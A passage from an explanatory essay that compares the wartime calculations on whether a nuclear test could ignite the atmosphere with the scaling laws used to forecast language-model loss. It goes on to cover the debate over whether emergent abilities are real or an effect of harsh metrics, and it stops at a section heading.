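LA-602 came out more than a year after the Trinity test, so nobody could have relied on it beforehand. Earlier calculations existed, but much of what is publicly known about them comes from later recollections. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the transcript of a 1991 interview with Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos. Bethe recalled that Teller raised the idea of atmospheric ignition in 1942 among a group of about eight physicists at Berkeley. While Oppenheimer went to tell Compton, Bethe worked out whether two nitrogen nuclei could overcome their repulsion and found it "incredibly unlikely". He thought this soon convinced Teller, and Oppenheimer too when he returned.

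Konopinski later did what Bethe called "much better calculations" at Los Alamos. He and Teller apparently wrote a still-unpublished report on the subject in 1943. It probably used reasoning similar to that in LA-602, but the public record doesn't show whether it contained the same safety factor.

Bethe, speaking almost fifty years later, remembered complete certainty, but others were less sure. By Compton's account, which Wiescher and Langanke summarise, he and Oppenheimer concluded in 1942 that more experiments were necessary. In October 1945, Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi that there was "not the remotest possibility" of a hydrogen bomb igniting the air, and that the risks had been greater at Trinity, when the conclusions depended on longer extrapolations from known facts. Teller wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, so he had a motive for making it look safe by comparison.

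Fermi jokingly took bets before Trinity on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. James Conant, who helped oversee the project, wrote that when he saw the flash he thought for an instant that it had. Bethe told Horgan that he never thought about atmospheric ignition that morning. He was worrying about the initiator, a part of the bomb he had helped to design.

Bethe (1946) published his own reasoning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in March 1946, five months before LA-602. He started from the temperatures that bombs actually produce. A bomb contains many times more inert material than nuclear explosive, which keeps the surrounding air or water to about 1 million degrees. Even at the centre of an ordinary star, at about 20 million degrees, protons would take several million years to consume the carbon. Bethe calculated that this is at least 10¹⁴ times slower than an explosion.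 Reactions in the cooler air or water near a bomb would be slower still.

Many scientists had written to ask Bethe why stars can burn if air cannot. He replied that a star's radiation takes a very long time to escape, which keeps the centre hot, whereas a bomb heats a small volume that radiation quickly cools. He also considered an unknown resonance at low energy, but even the strongest possible resonance left the result many powers of ten short of a chain reaction. He regarded the evidence from stars as supplementary, because estimates of their internal temperatures are partly theoretical.

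Bethe described the margins as "enormous", while the lowest margin in LA-602 is 1.6. These are compatible because Bethe's margins are for air at about 1 million degrees, and the 1.6 is for air more than 100,000 times hotter. Bethe's argument depends on an estimate of how hot a bomb makes its surroundings. A new design could change that temperature, and he wrote that any improved bomb would need a detailed study before a test. Konopinski and his colleagues did not need such an estimate for their main result because it covers every temperature, but this made their margin much smaller.

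### "Three in a million"

The best-known number in the story comes from a conversation with Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck described in *The American Weekly* in 1959, not from either calculation. In the passage that Yiu reproduces, Compton would not have gone ahead if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was supposedly "slightly less". The figure was therefore a limit on acceptable risk rather than an estimate of the risk.

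Horgan's retelling gives the number as one in three million, which is a ninth of the original figure. In 1975 Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, cited the original figure in the *Bulletin* when he warned that a nuclear explosion might still destroy the planet.

Bethe replied that there had never been any such probability: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. In 1991 he explained it somewhat differently, saying that Compton had never seen the calculations and so kept worrying. If so, Buck may have reported Compton's fears accurately.

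Whichever explanation is right, LA-602 could not have been the source of the figure. Its result is a ratio between two rates of energy flow. Turning that ratio into a probability would require estimating how likely the cross-section was to exceed 3.2 barns and how likely the argument was to be wrong. LA-602 contains neither estimate. Tegmark's proposed "Compton constant" is a probability, so LA-602 is not a precedent for calculating it.

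Soon after the war, Bethe told a Senate committee that it "seems extremely unlikely" that atomic bombs could ignite the air or sea, according to Time. When he called it "impossible" in the 1970s, there was more evidence for the stronger claim, because experimenters had by then measured the nitrogen reaction.

### Later measurements and general conditions

Concern about atmospheric ignition continued after 1946 because bombs became larger. Wiescher and Langanke write that hydrogen bombs could release up to a thousand times more energy than earlier weapons, and that underwater tests raised further concerns because water is denser than air and contains more hydrogen. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator that could fire nitrogen nuclei at targets.

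According to a history from Y-12, the Oak Ridge plant that housed the machine, Alexander Zucker and Harry Reynolds used it to measure the cross-section and concluded that the value was too small for ignition to be a credible threat. In that account, Zucker's task from the start was to find out whether a hydrogen bomb could ignite the air, but Wiescher and Langanke report his recollection that, for security reasons, nobody directly told the experimenters why the data mattered. In both accounts the measurements were reassuring, and Wiescher and Langanke add that fusion proved less probable than the geometric value implied.

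*Nuclear Reactions with Energetic Nitrogen Ions* (Reynolds, Scott and Zucker, 1953), an early paper from the same machine, is much less conclusive. It reported only the relative yields of radioactive products, which cannot by themselves show whether a cross-section is below 2 barns. The experiment also lacked a satisfactory nitrogen target, because the tantalum nitride used contained carbon and oxygen. The Oak Ridge conclusion presumably depended on other measurements.

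Better data came in 1982, when DeYoung published measurements of the products of nitrogen-nitrogen collisions at energies from 7 to 25 MeV, a range that begins just below the repulsion barrier assumed in LA-602. The fusion cross-section levelled off at a lower value than earlier patterns had suggested. It fluctuated by only 1–2%, so there was no sign in this range of a strong resonance that might have pushed it above the upper bound.

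A lower cross-section widens the margin, but Konopinski and his colleagues could still have overlooked a mode of burning. Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood addressed this possibility in *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves* (1979). They derived general conditions, rather than following one reaction, that a nuclear detonation would have to meet to travel indefinitely through a flat layer of gas or liquid. They covered detonations in which the matter is much hotter than the radiation, as in LA-602, and those in which the two have similar temperatures. They concluded that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could sustain a detonation "under any circumstances".

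Weaver and Wood also calculated that an ocean with about twenty times its actual share of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, could burn if an explosion of 20 million megatons set it off. That is 400,000 times the yield of the largest bomb ever tested. Their result is hard to reconcile with a letter that Roger Batzel, the director of their laboratory at Livermore, wrote in response to Dudley's warning. According to Yiu's summary, Batzel thought that even an ocean containing only deuterium could not sustain the reaction. The real ocean is safe on either account, but the experts seem to have disagreed about how much would have to change to make ignition possible.

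Neutrons from nuclear tests turned some of the nitrogen in the atmosphere into radioactive carbon-14, and by the 1960s the tests had doubled the relative concentration of carbon-14 in the air. Wiescher and Langanke note that LA-602 had not considered this reaction, which posed no danger of ignition.

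## How well small training runs forecast the loss of large ones

The ignition calculation set an upper limit on a reaction but did not predict how much of it would occur. Scaling laws, by contrast, give developers a best estimate of a large training run's loss, which they get by extending a curve fitted to small runs. The estimate can be very good when the large run differs from the small ones only in size. In the best-studied failure, the small models had problems that larger ones mostly escaped, and the fitted curve indicated the wrong direction.

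### The standard formula

The most widely used law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. Their team at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted this formula to the final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are constants, with published values E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

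E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. Nobody measures it directly, so its value comes from the fit. A/N^α is the added loss from having a limited number of parameters, since a model of finite size falls short of the perfect predictor however well it is trained. B/D^β is the added loss from limited training, since the model sees only a sample of text and takes a limited number of steps.

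Hoffmann and colleagues then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula's parameter term is 406.4 divided by 70 billion to the power 0.34 (about 4,870), which gives 0.083. Its data term is 410.7 divided by 1.4 trillion to the power 0.28 (about 2,520), which gives 0.163. Adding both to the floor of 1.69 gives a predicted loss of about 1.94. The loss would be the same if the next token always had seven equally likely options, compared with five or six at the floor.

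The formula also shows how to divide a fixed amount of computing power, C, between a larger model and more data. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so with C fixed, doubling the model's size halves the number of tokens it can be trained on. The loss is lowest when N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and D grows as C^(α/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, both grow as the square root of C. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio of tokens to parameters is then the same for every C. This ratio is usually given as about 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 is best only for minimising training loss with a fixed amount of training compute. Developers who want a model that takes less compute to run often train a smaller one for much longer.

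Chinchilla was a test of this advice. An earlier DeepMind model, Gopher, had used roughly the same computing power to train 280 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.99. Chinchilla predicted every part of a large, mixed collection of text better than Gopher did, and it also did better on a wide range of downstream tasks.

### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

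OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known forecast that a developer made in advance. OpenAI trained small models by the same method as GPT-4, each using at most one ten-thousandth of its computing power. It fitted their losses to a power law with a floor, L = aC^b + c, in which computing power (C) was the only variable. It then used the fit to forecast GPT-4's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the GPT-4 run began, without using any partial results from that run.

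OpenAI reports that its scaling law predicted GPT-4's loss with "high accuracy" but gives no figure for the error. It also withheld the model's size, data and computing power, so outsiders cannot calculate the error. Companies also have less reason to publish forecasts that failed. Even so, the plotted result lies close to a curve fitted to runs that used 10,000 times less computing power. This is good evidence that loss can be predictable over a very wide range of computing power when the training recipe stays the same.

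OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's scores on HumanEval, a set of problems in which a model must write Python functions, from small runs that used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by how difficult smaller models found them. Before GPT-4's training finished, OpenAI registered predictions of the average logarithm of the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate. Those for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

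This method works only where small models sometimes succeed. A pass rate of zero has no logarithm, and a very low one takes too many attempts to estimate. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the fit could solve at least once given many attempts. The forecast would not have covered abilities that the small models lacked completely, which are the most important to predict for safety.

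Each question in another task, Hindsight Neglect, describes a bet and its result, and asks whether the bet was a good decision given what the person knew beforehand. Accuracy had fallen as models grew, apparently because larger models were more influenced by the result, but GPT-4 did well. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss closely, but extending the earlier trend in accuracy on this task would have predicted a change in the wrong direction.

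### Why two influential laws disagreed

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues had earlier concluded that, as computing power C increases, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of data as C^0.27. Hoffmann and colleagues found exponents of about 0.5 for both. With a thousand times as much computing power, the best model under Kaplan's law is 155 times as large and trained on only 6.5 times as much data, while under Hoffmann's law both grow about 32 times.

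Developers followed Kaplan's advice for two years. OpenAI trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. Nvidia and Microsoft trained a 530-billion-parameter model on about half a token per parameter. Hoffmann's formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99, only 3% above Chinchilla's 1.94, although Gopher was four times too large. Loss changes slowly near the best split of computing power between model size and data, so a law can forecast loss well and still be far off about the best model size.

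In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues looked for the cause. They trained models of 5 to 901 million parameters in a set-up close to Kaplan's, then corrected one thing at a time. The table gives the exponent for the best model size after each correction, on a dataset of web text.

| Set-up | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
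| Close copy of Kaplan's | 0.84 |
| Count the computing cost of the final layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Fit the learning-rate decay to each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each size, without decay | 0.50 |

The reproduction gave a figure near 0.88, which Kaplan's team had also obtained before adjusting for batch size. The first correction counts the computation in the final layer, which turns a model's internal state into probabilities for the next token. Leaving this layer out understates the total computation by about 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest. Kaplan's team also used a long warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) gradually rises. Small models reached their best use of computing power before the warm-up ended. Training also adjusted the small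 models' parameters only a few hundred times, because each adjustment used a batch of more than 500,000 tokens.

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) put more weight on how Kaplan's team counted parameters. The team left out the embedding, a table that turns each token into a list of numbers. It is a negligible part of a large model but about half of a model with 20 million parameters. Pearce and Song used Hoffmann's formula to simulate runs at the sizes Kaplan had used, left the embedding out of the count, and got an exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on the constants, although the relationship over that range is not really a power law. They also trained five tiny models and got 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embedding.

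The two investigations differ on how much of the gap comes from counting. In Porian and colleagues' sequence of corrections, counting the final layer closes a little over a third of the gap. Both investigations reject Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation, that Kaplan's team failed to match the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run.

Each flaw distorted the forecasts so much because it affected small models most. A flaw whose effect shrinks as models grow changes the slope of the line on log-log axes, so the forecast's error increases with distance from the data. If a flaw instead raised every model's excess loss by the same proportion, the line would move up but keep its slope.

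### Errors in a published fit

Hoffmann and colleagues' formula also had faults, as the worked case suggests. For Chinchilla, the published constants make the data penalty about twice the size penalty, which implies that a smaller model with more data would have done better. Under those constants, the best ratio is about 70 tokens per parameter, but Chinchilla had 20, the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues' two other methods supported.

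*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), by Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI, gives the reason. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 training runs from a figure in the published paper, reading each loss from the colour of a dot. The published constants fitted these runs poorly. One cause was rounding: writing β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849 inflates the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The other was that the fitting program had stopped before it reached the best values, as one of the original study's lead authors confirmed.

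The early stop also made the results look far too certain. Hoffmann and colleagues reported a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for one exponent. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a range that narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, and the original study probably had fewer than 500.

Their refit gives E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. With these constants, the optimal ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with Chinchilla. The table shows the loss predicted from each set of constants for Chinchilla and for a model trained with a thousand times as much compute, with the increase split equally between size and data.

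| Constants | Floor | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published, Chinchilla | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Refitted, Chinchilla | 1.82 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
| Published, 1,000 times the computing power | 1.69 | 0.026 | 0.062 | 1.78 |
| Refitted, 1,000 times the computing power | 1.82 | 0.025 | 0.021 | 1.86 |

The two forecasts of Chinchilla's loss are within 2% of each other, even though one data penalty is more than double the other. A low floor with a large penalty gives nearly the same loss as a high floor with a small penalty, as long as the model is close to the data used for the fit. With a thousand times more computing power, the gap between the forecasts more than doubles, because most of the remaining loss is the floor. A forecast can be nearly correct in total even when its parts are wrong, as Oppenheimer's estimate of the critical mass was.

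Besiroglu and colleagues could find these errors because Hoffmann and colleagues had published a detailed figure. Many scaling studies publish too little for others to check whether their laws are right. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling, 45 of which stated a quantitative law. Only 28 described how they fitted the curve, 19 provided the analysis code, and 17 released the scores or the saved models. Most of those that reported the number of data points used fewer than 50, and only 13 of the 51 involved training a model with more than 2 billion parameters.

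### Tuning small models and extrapolating from them

Porian and colleagues' last correction was to tune the optimizer separately at each model size. Lourie and colleagues found that tuning matters more than anything else in fitting a law to small models. They fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, checked them at 67 and 134 million, and kept models of 268 million parameters for the final test.

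With 4 random combinations of settings per model size, no scaling law was visible. With 16, the law still could not be estimated reliably, with 64 it was clearly visible but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it was accurate. Other choices mattered less. Six ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable laws, which suggests that the dispute over whether to count embeddings matters less for forecasting loss than for advice about model size. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training cut the squared error on the test models by 98%, but the law was already visible without it.

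Small models need so much tuning because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the random combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher who tries four combinations therefore has about a 28% chance of finding a good one at the smaller size and a 73% chance at the larger. With so few tries, the small models will usually look worse than they are, and the fitted line will tilt as it did in Kaplan's study. Tuning small models thoroughly is practical because a single run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

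Even a well-tuned law becomes unreliable far from the data it was fitted to. Lourie and colleagues fitted several laws to independent samples of runs at the same four sizes. The laws agreed closely near the data but diverged farther from it, because their estimates of the loss floor varied widely.

The spread can change a practical decision. Lourie and colleagues compared placing normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside a network in a stable range, before each main block of the model with placing them after it. Developers today mostly place them before. The fitted laws implied that placing them after would eventually do better, at sizes beyond any tested, if each design had its own floor, but that placing them before would remain better if the two shared a floor. Lourie and colleagues could not tell from the data which assumption was right, so they relied on the comparison near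 the measured sizes, where placing the layers before was better.

Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, found a similar weakness in Hoffmann's original data. The standard formula describes the runs well when fitted to all of them. When they fitted it only to runs that used less computing power and predicted runs that used up to 50 times more, the predictions were worse, and they worsened as the gap widened. Hoffmann and colleagues had noticed some curvature, since lines fitted to the smallest, middle and largest thirds of their best runs implied different model sizes, but they left the matter to future work.

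Li and Maddison propose replacing the standard formula with one that also accounts for batch size and the number of updates. In tests on models of up to 2 billion parameters, the new formula predicted losses better than the standard one at up to 1,000 times the computing power used for fitting. So some of the standard formula's error comes from its form, and more small runs would not correct it.

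These results are compatible with OpenAI's success over a factor of 10,000. OpenAI had designed its training methods to behave predictably as models grew, and it needed to forecast one model from the same series, not to choose between designs. It also reported "high accuracy" without an error figure, so the forecast could have been off by an amount that would matter for other purposes. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer found no consensus in the literature on how far beyond its data a scaling law remains accurate.

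### Theories of the exponents

If a theory could derive the constants from something measurable, a developer could forecast the loss of a new recipe without fitting a new curve. Researchers have concentrated on the exponents, which set how quickly the loss falls.

*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) derives a scaling law from the data's intrinsic dimension, d, which is the number of independent ways the data vary. For images and sentences, d is far smaller than their raw size suggests. Suppose a model divides this d-dimensional space into small regions and fits a straight-line approximation in each. Halving the width of every region takes 2^d times as many regions, and so about 2^d times as many parameters, N. Halving the width also cuts the error of each approximation to a quarter, and the squared error to a sixteenth. The loss above the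 floor should therefore fall as N^(−4/d).

They tested this by training small networks to imitate other networks whose number of inputs they controlled, and the exponents came out close to 4/d. The agreement was much weaker for language models. Measurements inside a GPT-type model put the dimension d at 90 or more, which implies an exponent of about 0.044 or less, but the exponent in Kaplan's law is 0.076. This doesn't contradict the theory, which strictly predicts only that the exponent is at least 4/d, since data with a simple structure may be easier to learn. But the later exponent of 0.34 from Hoffmann and colleagues would correspond to a dimension of only about 12, even further from the measured value.

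*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extends the geometric account to the amount of data. The paper reports that merging the categories a network had to tell apart left the data exponent unchanged. This supports the idea that the exponent depends more on the structure of the inputs than on the particular task.

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) offer a theory based on discrete skills instead of smooth geometry. They suppose that a network learns the skills it uses most often first. If the frequency of use follows a power law, the total loss will too, even though each skill may appear suddenly. The prediction held on artificial data. For real language models, they automatically sorted behaviour into skills and found, tentatively, that the frequencies roughly matched the observed exponent. *Physics of Skill Learning*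 (2025) reports that the quantization model accurately predicts the exponent for parameters but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) attributes the size penalty to interference between a model's representations. A model represents each token or concept as a direction in a space with as many dimensions as the model's width, often a few thousand. It has to represent many more tokens and concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions overlap and interfere, which is called superposition. When many directions share a space, the square of their typical overlap is inversely proportional to the width. The size penalty should therefore halve when the width doubles, which is an exponent of 1.

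In a simplified model this held for many different patterns of word frequency. The measured exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04 in four families of open language models, and Liu and colleagues inferred 0.88 ± 0.06 for Hoffmann's models, both slightly below 1. The theory cannot predict α, because adding parameters also makes a model deeper and nobody knows how depth affects this part of the loss. Liu and colleagues expect depth to matter more above about 70 billion parameters, where developers have mostly stopped widening models. If so, a law fitted to models below that size may not hold for larger ones.

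*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct derivation so far. It predicts the data exponent from two properties of a body of text. The first, γ, describes how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as more of the preceding text is given. The second, β (a different quantity from Hoffmann's β), describes how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them.

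In this argument, random noise in measured correlations shrinks as one over the square root of the number of training tokens, D. A correlation at distance n has a strength of about n^(−β), so a model can detect it only if n is less than about D^(1/(2β)). More data therefore lets the model use text from further back. The uncertainty that remains with n tokens of usable context falls as n^(−γ), so the loss above the floor falls as D^(−γ/(2β)).

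Cagnetta and colleagues measured both properties in two collections of text and compared the resulting predictions with the learning curves of transformers they trained from scratch. The predicted data exponent is 0.185 ± 0.013 for short children's stories (γ = 0.325, β = 0.88) and 0.141 ± 0.025 for Wikipedia articles. The learning curves agreed with both predictions over most of the range tested, with no parameters adjusted to fit them. Because γ is too hard to measure by counting words, they used trained models to measure it, but different architectures gave consistent values.

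Cagnetta and colleagues tested the theory only where models could use a few tens of tokens of context. Commercial models train on trillions of tokens and can process more than 100,000 at once, and it is not known whether the same reasoning applies to them. Uncertainty in the exponent also makes long forecasts less precise. With a thousand times more Wikipedia text, the loss above the floor would fall by a factor of 2.6 on the central estimate, with a range of 2.2 to 3.1 within the stated error.

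These theories start from different premises and all produce power laws, so observing a power law does little to show which is right. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) also derives a power law, starting from word frequencies, but does not explain the values of the exponents. Numerical predictions are a better test, and the derivation from language statistics has done best on them, though only on small models and for one of the five constants.

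### How far the constants carry over

Physicists can carry a nucleus's cross-section over to a new assembly through the transport equation, but scaling constants depend on the training recipe. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted Hoffmann's formula to runs on a different collection of web text and obtained a floor of 1.87, with A about 521 and B about 1,488. With these constants, a model of Chinchilla's size and training length would have a loss of 2.02, compared with 1.94 under Hoffmann's published constants. The published constants would therefore not have forecast the loss on the new data. Some of the difference is expected, because one collection of text can be harder to predict than another, and some may come from the fitting, which assumed that α and β were equal.

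Changing the type of model has a similar effect. Diffusion language models fill in many tokens over repeated passes instead of writing them one at a time. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found exponents similar to those of ordinary language models, but making the best use of a given amount of computing power took 2.2 to 6.7 times more data than under Hoffmann's law.

The exponents seem to carry over to new data better than the other constants. When Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their study on other datasets, the exponent for the best model size was 0.50 for web text and 0.53 for code, close to the 0.49 from their main dataset. A developer with a new dataset can therefore reasonably expect to increase model size and the amount of training data at about the same rate, but won't know what loss will result.

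No accepted equation converts the constants of one recipe into those of another. Cagnetta and colleagues' formula comes closest, since a developer could measure the statistics of a new dataset and calculate how steeply the loss should fall. The formula doesn't give the floor or the size of the penalties, so it can't predict the loss itself. It also assumes that the architecture learns short-range structure quickly, and Cagnetta and colleagues expect that some simpler networks don't.

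OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 is therefore more like the wartime extrapolations from small uranium spheres than a calculation from cross-sections. A physicist who switches from uranium to plutonium can look up the new cross-sections and solve the same equation, but a developer who changes the data or architecture has to train another set of small models and fit the curve again.

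## Experiments on whether abilities emerge suddenly or only appear to

A developer who can forecast a model's loss still has to work out what the model will be able to do. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding scores covered only problems that its small models sometimes solved. Since 2022, researchers have disagreed about abilities that small models seem to lack completely. Some think these abilities appear abruptly at a certain size and so can't be predicted from smaller models. Others think they grow steadily but harsh scoring hides the growth.

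### The original claim

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They argued that such an ability can't be predicted just by extrapolating from the smaller models.

One of their examples was arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero at every size below 13 billion parameters, and then its score rose sharply. Google's LaMDA made a similar jump at 68 billion.

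Another example was Word in Context, a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance, even at their largest sizes. GPT-3's developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was at fault and proposed a different kind of model. Google then trained PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, without the proposed changes, and it beat chance. GPT-3's developers had therefore misjudged why their model failed, even though they knew it best.

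Those models are long out of date, and Wei and colleagues expected that better training data could lower the thresholds. They also anticipated the main objection to their claim, that a metric requiring an exact match could make gradual progress look like a jump. On six emergent tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. But they couldn't use this improvement to predict the model size at which scores would rise. Jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where a model makes a single choice and there are no intermediate steps to give credit for.

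### How a steady gain can look like a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo turned the objection into a simple mathematical model in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They assume that the loss per token on a task falls as a power law as language models grow. Loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, so the chance of getting one token right is exp(−loss), which rises smoothly. If the answer has L tokens and the metric requires all of them to be right, the chance of success is roughly the chance for one token raised to the power L. The table shows the result for an answer of 20 tokens.

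| Per-token accuracy | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all 20 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.80 to 0.90 adds only 11 percentage points to the success rate, but raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 70. A metric that counts wrong tokens would improve steadily over the whole range.

Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.70 would get all 20 tokens right about once in 1,250 attempts. On a test of 100 questions, it would have a 92% chance of scoring zero, and an observer might conclude that it lacked the ability entirely. Testing only a few model sizes also makes a curve look steeper, because the whole rise may occur between two of them.

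Schaeffer and colleagues tested these predictions by having four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When the answer had four or five digits, accuracy jumped at the largest sizes. They then re-scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer. By that measure, the models improved smoothly with size. Schaeffer and colleagues also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model got answers exactly right more often than chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as predicted.

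They could not query most of the other models with reported jumps, so they analysed the published BIG-Bench results. In a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had compiled by hand, more than 92% of the cases used one of two metrics: exact string match, or a multiple-choice grade that gives full marks if the model's most probable option is correct and nothing otherwise. Only 4 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed any emergence on this list. The 92% figure would be more informative alongside a count of how many BIG-Bench tasks used those two metrics overall.

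Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that a few curves could look emergent by chance because there are so many to look through. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and results from about 10 model families, which makes nearly 90,000 possible combinations.

They also produced jumps on purpose in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of emergence. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then invented a metric that counted only images with an error below a chosen cutoff, and by that metric the same networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. Transformers that classified handwritten characters, and an older type of network that classified digits, showed similar jumps when they had to get every image in a set right. These experiments prove that a metric can create the appearance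 of emergence, but not that it did so in any particular language task.

### How accurate the loss forecast would have to be

If a harsh metric causes the jump, a forecaster could in principle extrapolate the loss, which changes smoothly, and convert it into a success rate, but the conversion magnifies errors. If the correct answer has L tokens and the loss is the average over those tokens, the success rate is exp(−L × loss). An error of δ in the loss then changes the predicted success rate by a factor of exp(L × δ).

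If a forecaster predicts a loss of 0.02 per token on a 200-token answer, the predicted success rate is exp(−4), or 1.8%. If the true loss is 0.01, the model will succeed 13.5% of the time, about seven times as often. If it is 0.03, the model will succeed 0.25% of the time. Yet an error of 0.01 would be excellent in a forecast of pretraining loss. The published and corrected versions of Hoffmann's formula differ by about 0.03 on Chinchilla. An error of that size in the per-token loss on a 200-token answer would change the success rate by a factor of about 400.

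To predict success to within a factor of two, the forecaster would need to know the loss to within 0.0035 for a 200-token answer and to within 0.00035 for a 2,000-token answer. Because longer answers require more accurate forecasts, a smooth loss curve that is nearly right can still give a poor forecast of success.

By the same arithmetic, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.5%, it has the same chance of completing 138 steps, and at 99.9%, about 690. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relationship to argue that small gains in step accuracy can greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can complete, even when the gains are shrinking.

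Converting loss into a success rate also requires knowing the loss on the specific task's correct answers, which a scaling law for pretraining loss doesn't provide.

### Where the independence assumption fails

Raising a single per-token accuracy to the power L assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every token. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this assumption is untrue, but defend it as an approximation that reproduces the reported jumps.

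Part of the formula does not need this assumption. If a question has only one acceptable answer, the probability that a model samples that answer is exactly the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, provided each is conditioned on the correct tokens before it. Problems arise when a researcher replaces these probabilities with a single average.

Per-token accuracy doesn't by itself determine how often a model gets a whole answer right. A model that gets 95% of tokens right in 20-token answers will get about 36% of answers entirely right if errors are independent, none if every answer contains exactly one wrong token, and 95% if all the errors fall in 5% of the answers.

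Real errors seem to cluster. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports that only about 5–10% of tokens really depend on distant context, according to studies that have measured it, and that the rest become easier to predict as a text goes on. If a model has a 1% chance of error on each of 20 difficult tokens in a 200-token answer, and never misses the others, it will get the whole answer right 82% of the time. If all 200 tokens carried the same 1% risk, it would do so only 13% of the time.

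*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) also rejects the formula that assumes independent errors. In its account, small errors build up inside the model until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token, and the errors at different tokens are correlated. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* adds that accuracy per step isn't constant over a long task and that models sometimes correct their own mistakes. Many tasks also have more than one right answer. For example, two quite different programs can both work, so the chance of writing one particular program understates the chance of success.

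Harsh scoring still hides gradual progress when errors are correlated, so these failures don't restore the original case for emergence. But a forecaster has to know how errors cluster as well as how often they occur, and the clustering may change as models grow.

### Whether the harsh metric is the right one

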